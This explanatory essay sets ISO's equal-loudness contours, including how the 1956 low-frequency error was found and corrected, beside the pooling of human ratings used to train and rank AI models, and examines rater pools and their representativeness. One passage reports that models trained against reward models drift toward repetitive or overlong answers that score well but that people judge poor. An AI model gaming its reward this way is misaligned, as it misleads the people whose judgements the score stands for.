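# Averaging people into a standard: equal-loudness curves and the pooling of human ratings of AI outputs

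## What loudness curves and pooled ratings measure

An equal-loudness contour is a curve that shows how strong tones of different pitch must be for a typical listener to hear them as equally loud. The typical listener is an average over many people. Laboratories have measured such curves since 1927, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the current set. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now produce comparable averages. They ask many people to judge a model's writing, combine the answers into a single score, and use that score to train the model or rank it against competitors. Both methods turn private impressions, which no instrument can read, into numbers that people who took no part in the judging treat as measurements.

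### Reading a contour

A microphone can measure a pure tone's frequency and sound pressure level without a human listener. Frequency is the number of vibrations per second, in hertz (Hz), and people hear it as pitch. Sound pressure level is the tone's physical strength, in decibels (dB). It equals 20 × log₁₀(p/p₀), where p is the pressure of the sound wave and p₀ is a fixed reference pressure of 20 micropascals. The scale is logarithmic, so an extra 20 dB means ten times the pressure.

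Loudness depends on the ear as well as on the sound. *Loudness, Its Definition, Measurement and Calculation* (Fletcher and Munson, 1933) gives the example of a flute and a bass drum placed so that they sound equally loud. The drum's sound then reaches the ear with many times the intensity of the flute's. Fletcher and Munson worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where engineers needed a way to state the loudness of any steady noise, and a reading in decibels alone would have misled them.

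Fletcher and Munson measured loudness by matching. The experimenter plays the sound in question and then a 1,000 Hz reference tone, and adjusts the reference tone until the two seem equally loud. The level of the reference tone at that point is the sound's loudness level, now measured in phons. A 40-phon tone therefore sounds as loud as a 1,000 Hz tone at 40 dB. They chose 1,000 Hz for practical reasons. For example, the tone is simple to define, lies in the middle of the audible range, and has a wider range between barely audible and painful than most other sounds.

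An equal-loudness contour connects all the tones that share one loudness level. In the table that ISO (2023) publishes with its current standard, the 40-phon contour is at 40.0 dB at 1,000 Hz, by definition, and at 64.2 dB at 100 Hz, a low hum. The hum therefore needs about sixteen times the sound pressure to seem as loud as the 1,000 Hz tone. At 3,150 Hz, where hearing is more sensitive, 35.5 dB is enough.

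The contours are not parallel, so bass seems to fade more than higher tones when someone turns the volume down. At 80 phons the 100 Hz tone needs only 12.5 dB more than the 1,000 Hz tone, against 24.2 dB more at 40 phons. If both tones start at 80 phons and someone turns them down by 40 dB, the 1,000 Hz tone drops to 40 phons but the 100 Hz tone drops to about 25. The hearing threshold, the weakest level at which a person can detect a given tone, lies below the lowest contours. For practical purposes, ISO sets it at the level where the person answers correctly on half of repeated trials.

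Tones with the same phon value sound equally loud, but a tone of 80 phons is not twice as loud as a tone of 40. Fletcher and Munson distinguished loudness level, which is measured in phons, from loudness, the size of the sensation itself. To build a scale for loudness, they needed further experiments that compared listening with one ear and with two, and single tones with several tones sounding together.

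### The typical listener

People differ in which sounds they judge equally loud, so Fletcher and Munson defined loudness level by the judgement of "a typical listener". They wrote that the only way to determine a typical listener "is to use a number of observers who have normal hearing" and have them make the judgements. They defined the typical listener as someone who would give the same results as the average of a large number of such observers.

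Unlike a reading in decibels, a reading in phons therefore depends on the average of listeners' judgments, except at 1,000 Hz, where the two agree by definition. In ISO's tables, a 100 Hz tone at 60 dB has a loudness level of 34.3 phons. A different group of listeners might have put the same tone at 32 or 37.

The current standard keeps this construction and specifies whose judgments are averaged. ISO says a normal contour "represents the average judgment" of people aged 18 to 25 who have no sign of ear disease, no wax blocking the ear canals, no history of undue noise exposure, no history of taking drugs that can damage hearing, and no family history of hearing loss. They listen with both ears to pure tones from a source directly in front of them, in a space without noticeable reflections. Most people are outside this age range. This does not make the contour wrong, but "equally loud" here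 means equally loud on average to these listeners under these conditions.

The zero of the scale is a convention, unlike the shape of the curves, which is a finding about people. Fletcher and Munson considered setting the zero at the average threshold for a 1,000 Hz tone, but decided against it because the threshold varies with the person, with age and with how the tone is presented. They instead chose a round physical number, 10⁻¹⁶ watts per square centimetre, which is near the threshold of a listener with slightly better hearing than average. Their own listeners' threshold was 3 dB higher.

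The 1933 equal-loudness curves were based on eleven people. When one of them repeated a match, the answers varied around that person's own average. This variation is the within-person spread, and Fletcher and Munson noticed that it was smaller than the distance between individual averages and the group average. The between-person spread is how much people differ from one another after the analyst removes each person's own inconsistency. Repeating the question reduces the uncertainty from within-person spread, but not the chance that the eleven people were unusual. Fletcher and Munson concluded that more representative values would require a larger group.

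### From ratings to scores

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, first learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers. Many other qualities developers want, such as tone or harmlessness, have no single correct answer to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey of the field, notes that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers therefore collect people's judgements of answers.

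Raters are people who judge model outputs. Some give scores, either on a numerical scale or as points against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Others make pairwise comparisons, usually by choosing the better of two outputs but sometimes by choosing the one that has more of some other quality. Deciding which of two tones is louder is also a pairwise comparison. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback, in which models were asked who the South African president is. One model's answer was Jacob Zuma. Another's was Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, with advice to check recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer.

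The Bradley–Terry model is a formula that converts such choices into scores. If outputs A and B have scores a and b, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is about 2.718. With a = 2 and b = 1 the probability is 0.73, so the formula predicts that raters will choose A in about 73 comparisons out of 100. In practice the calculation runs in the opposite direction. The choices are known, and a computer searches for the scores under which those choices would have been most probable. The result is a pooled score, a single number that combines many people's judgements.

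This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every output's score changes none of the predicted choices, so the zero is arbitrary here too. Unlike a pooled score, though, forty phons refers to a particular tone that any laboratory can produce. A pooled score of 2 has meaning only within the set of outputs, raters and questions it came from, so comparing it with a score from another set requires a link between the two sets.

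Raters can judge only a small part of what a model might write. To cover the rest, developers train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to predict the score an output would get. They often build it from an existing language model by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The algorithm also applies a penalty to keep the language model from moving too far from its starting point. This is the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some newer methods omit the reward model and train the language model directly on the recorded choices. The best known of these, direct preference optimisation, still relies on the Bradley–Terry formula.

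A human-voted leaderboard applies the same arithmetic to whole models. Two models answer the same prompt, a person votes for one of the answers, and the votes from many comparisons give each model a score and a rank.

An average of people's ratings may describe existing outputs accurately enough but still be a bad target for producing new ones. A language model in training changes to suit its reward model, including the reward model's errors, whereas tones do not change to suit a loudness curve. Liu and colleagues describe models that come to write repetitive or overlong answers, which score well but which people then judge to be poor.

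### Where human ratings still enter

Human raters now do a smaller share of the scoring than this description suggests. Programs can check many answers in mathematics and coding, and for other tasks a language model can judge answers at a much lower cost than a person. According to Liu and colleagues, automatic checks capture only a narrow notion of quality, and human feedback remains necessary where the task is subjective or depends on context. They call human evaluation the "gold standard" but acknowledge that it is expensive and hard to scale.

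Developers' own documents from 2026 support this, though briefly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 has a short section on paid workers who help to improve the company's models "through preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", the last meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. The section shows that people still supply preferences at a leading company, but it gives no numbers for how much those preferences count relative to other signals. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* lists both automated and human evaluations among the checks run throughout training and afterwards, but the safety results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card come only from automated evaluations. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* also cites "human evaluations such as Arena", a leaderboard of the kind described above, as evidence that Google's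 openly available Gemma 4 models perform comparably to larger ones.

Sometimes the human contribution is second-hand. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training, collects no new human labels for its reward signal. It uses an existing public reward model to score the new model's answers, and deducts points for length. The prompts come from a well-known collection of human preferences, but the training ignores the preferences. Any human judgement that reaches the new model in this stage comes through the reward model, which may also pass on any peculiarities of the people who made those earlier judgements.

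Rubrics also depend on people, because somebody has to decide what earns points. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics with pairwise preferences on 30 legal tasks, treating them as the two dominant forms of supervision where no answer key exists. For each task, a model wrote answers at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers scored answers against rubrics written by other legal experts, and also chose between answers in pairs. The pairwise choices recovered the intended order much better, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 (1 would be perfect agreement) against 0.150 for the rubrics, and took less than half the time. The pattern was the same when AI graders did the work. The result may be particular to these rubrics and to this way of producing answers of different quality.

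Comparing AI graders with human experts in this way is common practice, and it is the main reason pooled human ratings matter more than their shrinking share of the work suggests. An AI judge substitutes for human raters, so it is usually tested by how well it agrees with people. Liu and colleagues describe the statistical problem as how closely the AI's preferences match human ones and how its biases affect the training that follows. They note that many systems keep some human supervision to anchor quality. If the human rating is an average over people who disagree, an AI judge can match it closely and still be a poor guide to what many of them want.

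In the earlier example, 73 per cent of ratings favoured answer A. Every rater might lean mildly towards A and waver from one occasion to the next, or 73 raters in 100 might firmly prefer A while the other 27 firmly prefer B. The formula gives the same scores in both cases. Fletcher and Munson could tell these two kinds of spread apart because their 1933 listeners could repeat their matches.

A pooled score can also change over time, which is called drift, whatever the cause. People's preferences may have changed, or different people may be answering. Drift can also come from a context effect, a shift in judgement caused by the other items shown, their range or their order, as when a middling answer looks good after several bad ones. A change in the calculation can also move the result, as in 2023, when an improved formula moved ISO's contours by up to 0.6 dB. One safeguard is to include an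 anchor item, which people judge again in every round so that the rounds can be compared. The loudness standard and the pooled rating therefore raise the same questions about what a single standard hides about the people behind it and what makes it change.

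## How the loudness standard was made and corrected, 1927 to 2023

From 1961 to 2003, the official equal-loudness contours were badly wrong for low tones. ISO had taken them from the study with the most listeners, up to 120. An earlier study with eleven listeners came much closer to modern measurements, at least for fairly quiet sounds. Using more listeners, the usual remedy for an unreliable average, did not prevent the error.

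In *Precise and Full-range Determination of Two-dimensional Equal Loudness Contours*, Suzuki, Mellert and colleagues reviewed nineteen studies of equal loudness. They used twelve of them, all from 1983 or later, to draw the curves that ISO adopted in 2003. The table below lists these twelve after the five best-known earlier studies.

The methods in the last column are different ways to find the point where two tones sound equally loud. With adjustment, the listener turns a control until the tones match. With fixed levels, the experimenter chooses a set of levels beforehand, and the listener only says which tone is louder. With tracking, the level drifts up or down and the listener keeps reversing its direction. With bracketing, the experimenter closes in on the match from above and below. Adaptive methods use the listener's earlier answers to choose the next level.

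| Year | Researchers | Listeners | Earphones or loudspeaker | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | Kingsbury | 22 | Earphone, one ear | Adjustment |
| 1933 | Fletcher and Munson | 11 | Earphones, corrected to loudspeaker listening | Fixed levels |
| 1937 | Churcher and King | 10 | Loudspeaker (disputed) | Fixed levels |
| 1955 | Zwicker and Feldtkeller | 8 | Earphones with a correcting filter | Tracking |
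| 1956 | Robinson and Dadson | 90 and 30 | Loudspeaker | Fixed levels |
| 1983 | Kirk | 14 | Pressure chamber | Adaptive |
| 1984 | Møller and Andresen | 20 | Pressure chamber | Adaptive |
| 1989 | Betke and Mellert | 13–49 | Loudspeaker | Fixed levels |
| 1989 | Suzuki and others | 9–32 | Loudspeaker | Fixed levels |
| 1990 | Fastl and others | 12 | Loudspeaker | Fixed levels |
| 1990 | Watanabe and Møller | 10–12 | Loudspeaker | Bracketing |
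| 1994 | Poulsen and Thøgersen | 29 | Loudspeaker | Bracketing |
| 1997 | Lydolf and Møller | 27 | Loudspeaker; pressure chamber for the lowest tones | Adaptive |
| 1997 | Takeshima and others | 9–30 | Loudspeaker | Fixed levels |
| 1999 | Bellmann and others | 12 | Loudspeaker; pressure chamber for the lowest tones | Adaptive |
| 2001 | Takeshima and others | 7–32 | Loudspeaker | Adaptive |
| 2002 | Takeshima and others | not listed | not listed | not listed |

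A pressure chamber is a small closed space in which loudspeakers vary the air pressure evenly around the listener. A range in the table means that the number of listeners varied between measurements. Suzuki and colleagues plot the 2002 data but omit that study from their list of methods. They list Churcher and King as using a free field (a loudspeaker in a space without noticeable reflections), but Møller and Lydolf (2000), in *Background for revising equal-loudness contours*, write that the pair used headphones.

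### The early measurements

Kingsbury's 22 listeners heard tones through a telephone receiver held to one ear and compared them with a 700 Hz tone. He did not relate the levels in the receiver to levels in a free field, so nobody could convert his results directly into decibels for ordinary listening. Suzuki and colleagues left his data out for this reason.

Fletcher and Munson based their 1933 curves on eleven listeners, half as many as Kingsbury used. Each data point is the median of 297 judgements, which makes it easy to mistake the curves for an average over many listeners, as popular accounts often do. The listeners sat in a soundproof booth, heard the test tone and then the reference tone for a second each, heard the pair again, and worked a switch to show which was louder. They could not see one another's switches and could not answer "equal". For each test tone at each level, the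 reference tone was played at nine levels, and every listener judged each of the nine three times, giving 27 answers per listener and 297 for the group.

The listeners judged ten frequencies besides the 1,000 Hz reference. Fletcher and Munson drew smooth curves to fill in the rest, because they believed from the way the ear works that the true contours must be smooth. To account for the effect of the earphones, they had eleven observers match tones in the earphones against tones from a loudspeaker, and used the results to calculate a correction for each frequency. They warned that one person's correction could differ considerably from the average, because ear canals differ in size and shape.

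They then compared their results with Kingsbury's. After allowing for the difference between listening with one ear and with two, they found that the two sets agreed well between 100 and 2,000 Hz and differed somewhat outside that range. The agreement was some evidence that the eleven listeners were not an unusual group.

Churcher and King then tested ten listeners, and Zwicker and Feldtkeller tested eight. Zwicker and Feldtkeller corrected their earphones with an electronic filter, but Lydolf and Møller (2000), in *Measurements of equal-loudness contours between 20 Hz and 1 kHz*, note that the filter was based on a very sparse comparison of earphone and loudspeaker listening. By 1955, four studies over almost thirty years had tested at most 51 people in total.

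Robinson and Dadson more than doubled that number in a single study. At the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, England, they tested one group of 90 people aged 16 to 63 and another of 30 with an average age of 30. The listeners heard most of the tones from a loudspeaker in a free field. For the lowest tones, they sat with their head and shoulders inside a duct that carried the sound wave past them. The measurements ran from 25 Hz to 15,000 Hz and up to 129 dB. Robinson (1958), in *A new determination of the equal-loudness contours*, pointed out that the comparatively large number of listeners let the laboratory sort the results by sex and age, and that age was the dominant influence on hearing at high frequencies.

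On paper, this study was better in almost every respect. It tested more people, covered a wider range of tones and levels, and required no conversion from earphone measurements.

### From one study to a standard

ISO's acoustics committee took up equal loudness in 1957 and circulated a draft in 1959. Twenty-six of ISO's member national standards organisations approved it, and only Germany opposed it. ISO published the result in 1961 as Recommendation R226. Its bibliography listed four studies, but Møller and Lydolf concluded from the numbers that ISO had used only Robinson and Dadson's. They note the irony that people often call equal-loudness contours "Fletcher-Munson curves".

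The 1961 document also included contours beyond the range of its data. It gave contours from 6 to 140 phons, in steps of two phons, and from 20 Hz upwards. Robinson and Dadson had measured nothing below 25 Hz or above 129 dB, so the committee must have extrapolated the contours at the lowest frequencies and the highest levels.

In February 1985 the German member body proposed a full revision. It argued that the official contours were wrong between 200 and 1,000 Hz, at least at levels around 70 dB, and cited recent work by Eberhard Zwicker and his co-workers at the Technical University of Munich. It said this work had confirmed several earlier studies, including those of 1933 and 1937. Sone and Suzuki, in *Loudness and Perception of Sound*, describe the suspicious feature as a dip near 400 Hz, which the 1933 curves did not have. The case for an error combined a listening experiment with a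 calculation using Zwicker's method of estimating loudness. Two Danish studies, Kirk's and Møller and Andresen's, had also produced low-frequency data by then, but the German proposal did not use them.

The complaint arrived while ISO was renewing the 1961 document, as its rules required. The working group could not use the new data without replacing the document's whole technical basis, so it finished the renewal and began a full revision in parallel. All 26 member bodies voted for the renewed text in 1985, and ISO published it in 1987. The contours became a standard rather than a recommendation, though their basis was already in doubt and the data had hardly changed. The committee prudently lowered the top frequency from 15,000 to 12,500 Hz and the highest levels by 20 dB or more, and removed references to studies it had not used.

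### Eighteen years of revision

The revision took so long partly because the new studies produced conflicting results. Laboratories in several countries measured both hearing thresholds and equal loudness in the late 1980s. Møller and Lydolf report that the threshold data were fairly consistent across laboratories, but the loudness data still differed significantly. In 1988 the working group listed preferred test conditions to make later experiments more comparable. It also separated the work on thresholds from the work on contours. ISO published the thresholds in their own standard in 1996 and postponed the contours to await more data and an explanation of the conflicting results.

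Lydolf and Møller, for example, made their measurements under the preferred conditions at Aalborg University in Denmark. They tested 27 people with normal hearing for about six hours each, spread over three days. Low tones at high levels are hard to produce in an open room, so they used an echo-free room for tones above 50 Hz and a chamber of about one cubic metre for tones below 100 Hz, where 17 people took part. They could not play the 1,000 Hz reference tone in a well-defined way in the chamber, so each listener first matched a 100 Hz tone to it in the echo-free room, and that match became the listener's reference in the chamber. Each match took about 13 answers and just under a minute.

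Suzuki and colleagues could use a study only if its results could be linked to a 1,000 Hz tone. Whittle's *The Audibility of Low Frequency Sounds* describes an earlier attempt to extend the contours down to 3.15 Hz. His listeners compared a 25 Hz tone with one of 50 Hz, then a 12.5 Hz tone with the 25 Hz tone, and so on down, an octave at a time. To guard against accumulating errors, he also had them compare some tones two or three octaves apart. But they never compared the 50 Hz tone with one of 1,000 Hz, so Suzuki and colleagues could not express the results in phons and excluded the study. They also excluded a 1994 study by Müller and Fichtl because its listeners had sorted tones into loudness categories, a procedure that context effects easily disturb.

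That left four complete sets of older contours (1933, 1937, 1955 and 1956) and the twelve recent studies. The recent studies differed in detail but showed similar trends. None of the older sets matched them acceptably over the whole range of frequencies and levels, so Suzuki and colleagues excluded all four and fitted one formula to the recent data to obtain smooth contours.

Suzuki's team of nine, from Japan, Germany, Denmark and the United States, worked from 2000 to 2003. Japan supplied about 40 per cent of the data, according to *Full Revision of International Standards for Equal-Loudness Level Contours (ISO 226)* (2003), an announcement from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). ISO issued the new standard on 15 August 2003, eighteen years after the German proposal.

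The new contours covered a narrower range than those of 1961. Suzuki and colleagues stopped the 90-phon contour at 4,000 Hz for lack of data. They drew the 100-phon contour as a dotted line, and only up to 1,000 Hz, because only one institute had measured it. The 10-phon contour is also dotted because there were no measurements between the threshold and 20 phons. In the current edition, ISO still treats its formula as only informative below 20 phons.

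That edition appeared in 2023 and uses the same loudness data as the previous one. In *Revision of ISO 226 "Normal Equal-Loudness-Level Contours" from 2003 to 2023 edition* (2024), Suzuki, Takeshima and Kurakata give three reasons for the changes. ISO had lowered the hearing threshold at 20 Hz by 0.4 dB in 2019. The committee also adopted a value from a 2004 journal article for the exponent that relates loudness to physical intensity, and it rewrote the formulas to keep the right number of significant digits. The two editions differ by at most 0.6 dB, and the three authors regard them as the same for practical purposes.

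ISO 532-1, a 2017 standard for calculating the loudness of many kinds of sound, still includes a method designed to match the 1987 contours. Sottek, Lobato and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling the ISO 226:2023 Equal-Loudness-Level Contours by Standardized Loudness Methods*, tested it on pure tones from 100 to 10,000 Hz. Its contours differed from ISO's 2023 contours by 5.6 dB (a root-mean-square average, which gives large differences extra weight) and from the 1987 contours by only 2.8 dB. A method based on Sottek's own model of hearing came closest to the 2023 contours, at 1.6 dB. Engineers who use ISO 532-1 on low tones may therefore still repeat part of the 1956 error, twenty years after ISO corrected the contours.

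### The size of the 1956 error

In *Equal-loudness-level contours for pure tones*, the article behind the 2023 exponent, Suzuki and Takeshima (2004) found that Robinson and Dadson's older curves were often off by as much as 14 dB compared with the new contours. The differences were most pronounced below 500 Hz. Lydolf and Møller similarly found differences of 10 to 15 dB between 50 and 200 Hz at low and medium levels, and AIST gives a maximum of about 15 dB.

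The 1956 contours were too low in this region, so they understated the sound pressure that low tones needed to reach a given loudness. A difference of 14 dB is a factor of five in pressure and 25 in energy. The current 40-phon contour is at 64.2 dB at 100 Hz. If the old one was 14 dB too low there, it would have been at 50.2 dB. Under ISO's present formula, a 100 Hz tone at 50.2 dB has a loudness level of about 22 phons, which is faint. An engineer who relied on the old contour would have rated it at 40 phons, which is moderately loud.

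Fletcher and Munson's 1933 contour for 40 phons, by contrast, agrees closely with the modern one across a wide range of frequencies. This was lucky for noise measurement, because the A-weighting filter in sound level meters derives from their contour. Their 20-phon contour is also similar to the modern one, but above 40 phons their contours are too high for tones below 1,000 Hz, the opposite of Robinson and Dadson's error. Suzuki and Takeshima describe the two sets as similar overall in the middle frequencies, up to 60 phons.

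Both older studies also missed a bump of a few decibels that appears in modern contours between 1,000 and 2,000 Hz, where the head and outer ear slightly weaken the sound on its way in. Fletcher and Munson tested no frequency between those two, and Robinson and Dadson tested only one, so more listeners would not have revealed the bump.

"Error" here means distance from the modern contours, which could also have faults. The evidence against Robinson and Dadson's 1956 curves is that several laboratories, using different listeners, equipment and methods, got similar results, all of which differed from those curves at low frequencies.

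### Could it have been an unlucky sample?

The standard error measures how far the average of a random sample is likely to fall from the average of the whole population. It depends on how much people differ and on how many of them take part:

standard error = s / √n

where s is the between-person standard deviation and n is the number of listeners. For s, 5 dB will serve as a rough figure. It describes how much hearing thresholds vary among people with normal hearing, and it stands in here for the variation in their loudness matches. With Fletcher and Munson's 11 listeners, the standard error is 5/√11, or 1.5 dB. With the smaller of Robinson and Dadson's two groups, 30 people, it is 5/√30, or 0.9 dB. For their 90 listeners it is about 0.5 dB.

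About 95 per cent of random samples have an average within two standard errors of the true average. Two standard errors are 3 dB for eleven listeners and a little under 2 dB for thirty. A discrepancy of 14 dB is about fifteen standard errors for the group of thirty.

The stand-in figure could be too small, because matching a low hum to a much higher tone is harder than detecting a faint sound. But the conclusion would hold even if the figure were much too small. If s were 10 dB, the standard error for thirty listeners would be only 1.8 dB. For a 14 dB error to be a chance deviation of two standard errors, s would have to be about 38 dB, which is the entire difference between the hearing threshold and the 40-phon contour at 100 Hz.

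Fletcher and Munson themselves gave a "probable error" of 1 to 2 dB for their combined results. Probable error is an older measure, the distance within which half of all results should fall, and it equals about two thirds of a standard error. Their figure is therefore equivalent to a standard error of roughly 1.5 to 3 dB, again far too small to produce a gap of 14 dB.

An unlucky sample of listeners is therefore a very poor explanation. Something must have pushed most of the answers in the same direction, and averaging does not remove an error that people share. If a procedure makes everyone set a low tone 14 dB too low, the average of 10,000 listeners will still be 14 dB too low, even with a standard error of 0.05 dB. Similarly, more votes on AI outputs narrow the margin of error around a model's score, but if longer answers win votes merely for being long, the score will still include that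 advantage.

The sample could also have been systematically unrepresentative. Robinson and Dadson's larger group included people as old as 63, well above the age range in today's standard. But Robinson found that age matters mainly at high frequencies, and the error is at low ones.

### Changed ears or faulty equipment

Perhaps Robinson and Dadson measured correctly, and people's hearing changed between the 1950s and the 1980s. A loss of sensitivity to low tones would explain why the newer contours were higher. It should also have raised the hearing threshold, the weakest level people can hear, so thresholds can be used to test this explanation.

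The thresholds hardly changed. Suzuki and colleagues report that recent threshold measurements agree well with one another and with Robinson and Dadson's threshold curve. They included the 1956 threshold data in their calculation but rejected the loudness data from the same laboratory. In a single experiment, Lydolf and Møller found loudness contours 10 to 15 dB above the old standard at low frequencies, but thresholds that matched the standard thresholds from 20 Hz to 1,000 Hz.

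Møller and Lydolf found that the threshold curve in the 1987 standard, which came from Robinson and Dadson's 1956 data, differs from ISO's 1996 curve by at most 3.8 dB. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 1996 curve draws on eight investigations, including Robinson and Dadson's, so the two curves were bound to agree to some extent. The effect of the overlap is probably small. If all eight investigations counted equally, removing the 1956 data would widen the largest gap only to about 4.3 dB.

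The 1933 results make a change in people's hearing even less likely as an explanation. Fletcher and Munson's 40-phon contour resembles the modern one, so hearing would have had to change between 1933 and 1956 and then change back. In principle, people's sense of loudness could have shifted while their thresholds stayed the same, but that shift would also have had to reverse.

Stable thresholds are also evidence against a simple calibration fault. If the laboratory's instruments had read 14 dB too low at some frequency, they would have done so for faint and loud tones alike, and the 1956 thresholds would be wrong by the same amount. A fault that appeared only at higher levels would not affect the thresholds. For example, a loudspeaker driven too hard adds overtones to a low-frequency tone, and because the ear is more sensitive to the overtones, the tone seems louder than it should. Listeners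 would then match it at too low a level, which is the direction of the 1956 error. But such a fault should cause the largest errors at high levels, and Møller and Lydolf found the most severe deviations at low levels.

The difference between earphones and loudspeakers does not explain the error either. Robinson and Dadson's 1956 loudspeaker results disagreed with Fletcher and Munson's earphone results, but most of the recent studies also used loudspeakers, and at 40 phons their results were close to the earphone curve.

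The cause of the 1956 error is still not settled, but the experimental procedure is a strong candidate. Sone and Suzuki deliberately produced a dip near 400 Hz by holding the test tone at one level and varying the reference tone, as Robinson and Dadson had done, which makes a context effect a plausible cause. Their result most directly explains the feature that first raised doubts in 1985, but the largest errors are at lower frequencies, between 50 and 200 Hz. Møller and Lydolf wrote in 2000 that biases in method and other experimental differences had "mostly" explained the disagreements between laboratories.

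## Choosing whose judgements count

Anyone who builds a standard from people's judgements must first choose a target population, the people the average should describe, and then find a sample to test. The sample does not always match the target population. ISO's *Normal Equal-Loudness Contours for Pure Tones and Normal Threshold of Hearing* (1961) gave contours for people aged 18 to 25, but Robinson and Dadson, whose data ISO used, had tested people as old as 63. An appendix gave formulas for adjusting the contours to other ages, up to 60.

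### Young listeners with healthy ears

ISO's definition of a normal listener has become stricter about health. In 1961 it required only normal general health, no sign of ear disease and no wax in the ear canals. The next edition, ISO's *Acoustics* (1987), excluded people with a history of undue exposure to noise, but widened the age range from 18–25 to 18–30. In 2003 ISO went back to the narrower range and added the current exclusions for family hearing loss and harmful drugs.

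The 1987 edition explains such limits. Loudness varies "in detail from person to person", but a single central value can describe a group of people within a narrow age band who have no hearing impairments. An average over all ages would depend heavily on how many older people a laboratory happened to recruit.

The limits also make laboratories' results comparable. If two laboratories test healthy 20-year-olds and get different contours, age and hearing loss are unlikely to be the reason, so the researchers can look for a fault in the method. The rules about listening position have the same purpose. A listener's head and body disturb the sound around them, so ISO defines the sound pressure level as the level with the listener absent, at the point where the centre of their head would be.

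The data behind the current contours fit the target population much better than the 1956 data did. Suzuki and colleagues list ages for ten of their twelve studies. In eight, every listener was between 18 and 25. Of the other two, one included 17-year-olds and one included people up to 30.

The drawback is that the contours leave out most people, including a 60-year-old with excellent hearing for that age and a healthy 22-year-old with a family history of hearing loss. In the graphs in the 1961 appendix, the curve for ages 18 to 25 lies above those for older groups, so the same tone sounds quieter to older listeners. The 2003 and 2023 editions have no such appendix. An engineer who designs a warning tone for a care home therefore cannot use ISO's contours to predict how loud the residents will find it.

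Basing a standard on a narrow group of people matters little for some purposes. ISO publishes the hearing thresholds that accompany the equal-loudness curves in a series on calibrating hearing-test equipment. A healthy young ear is a useful zero point for these tests because they measure how far a patient's hearing departs from it. A pooled score for AI outputs, however, serves as a training target, so people outside the sample get a product built to suit the people in it.

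### Did 40 per cent of the data come from Japan?

ISO's definition does not specify nationality, so where the listeners lived depended on which laboratories took part. AIST put Japan's share of the 2003 data at about 40 per cent but did not explain what it had counted. Sorting the twelve studies by laboratory location gives a rough check on that figure.

| Country | Studies | Share of studies | Listeners, taking the largest number for each study |
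|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 5 | 42% | 102 |
| Japan | 4 | 33% | 94, plus those in the 2002 study |
| Germany | 3 | 25% | 73 |

Japan supplied a third of the studies, and Denmark supplied more. Japan's share of the listeners is 35 per cent without the 2002 study, for which Suzuki and colleagues list no number, and would reach 40 per cent if that study had about 23 listeners. Japan's share of the individual measurements could be higher than its share of the studies, because its laboratories covered most of the frequency range while most of the Danish ones measured only low tones. The 40 per cent figure is plausible as a share of the data, but it does not establish that 40 per cent of the listeners were Japanese.

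The mix of countries also changes along the curve. Among the studies with a listed range, only Danish and German ones went below 31.5 Hz, and three of the five that went above 1,000 Hz were Japanese. Suzuki and colleagues describe no weighting by country, so a laboratory's influence on the contour at a given frequency depended on how much it had measured there.

A pool of this kind is a convenience sample, made up of people whom willing laboratories could recruit. It can show that a result is not peculiar to one laboratory. None of the twelve studies came from Africa, South America or South Asia, however, so the pool cannot give an average for the world's young adults. It is also a poor way to look for national differences, because each country's listeners used their own laboratory's equipment and procedure. A gap between the Danish and Japanese results could have come from either the people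 or the method.

ISO's contours therefore rely on the assumption that healthy young ears work much the same way everywhere. Results from three countries agree, which supports the assumption, and there is no obvious reason for the ear to work differently in Brazil. It would be much harder to defend the assumption that people everywhere want much the same things from a chatbot.

### Early contractor pools

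OpenAI's early papers described their raters in some detail. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 21 of the raters answered a voluntary, anonymous survey, and of those, 45 per cent were American and 30 per cent Filipino. The paper argued that when raters might disagree about how a model should behave, the pool should include members of the groups the model will affect.

A count of raters can overstate how many people shaped the result. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a model that searched the web to answer questions, reports 56 contractors, but five of them supplied about half the data. The effective number of raters allows for this:

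effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where each p is one person's share of the data. If 56 people contribute equally, the effective number is 56. If five people supply 10 per cent each and the other 51 share the remaining half equally, it is about 18, and any more uneven split makes it lower. As far as differences between people are concerned, the average is then no more reliable than one from 18 people who each did the same amount of work.

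InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the best-documented early case. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI report hiring about 40 contractors. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, 53 per cent of them were from South-East Asia and 17 per cent from the United States. Three quarters were under 35, and 90 per cent had a university degree. To save money, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each.

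OpenAI chose these contractors partly by how well they recognised sensitive content and partly by how often they agreed with its researchers on a labelling task. ISO's definition has no equivalent of the second test. It requires listeners of a certain age and health, and accepts whatever they judge to be equally loud. If a laboratory admitted only listeners whose matches agreed with the experimenter's, its contour would partly measure the experimenter's hearing. Some screening of this kind is reasonable for AI ratings, because contractors may misunderstand the instructions or pay no attention, but a test of agreement cannot distinguish these contractors from careful ones whose values differ from the researchers'.

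Ouyang and colleagues discuss this under the heading "Who are we aligning to?" The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases. OpenAI's customers supplied the prompts, and for most of the project the company chose customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences, and they call the contractors "clearly not representative" of the people the models would affect.

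Later disclosures have been less detailed. *Decoding Alignment* found no further information about the raters for GPT-4 and OpenAI's follow-up work. The ages of GPT-4's raters are not public, although those of the listeners in Kirk's 1983 loudness-matching study are. The most detailed recent accounts of raters come from public datasets and leaderboards, whose raters may or may not resemble the private pools that companies use for training.

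### Datasets that record who the raters are

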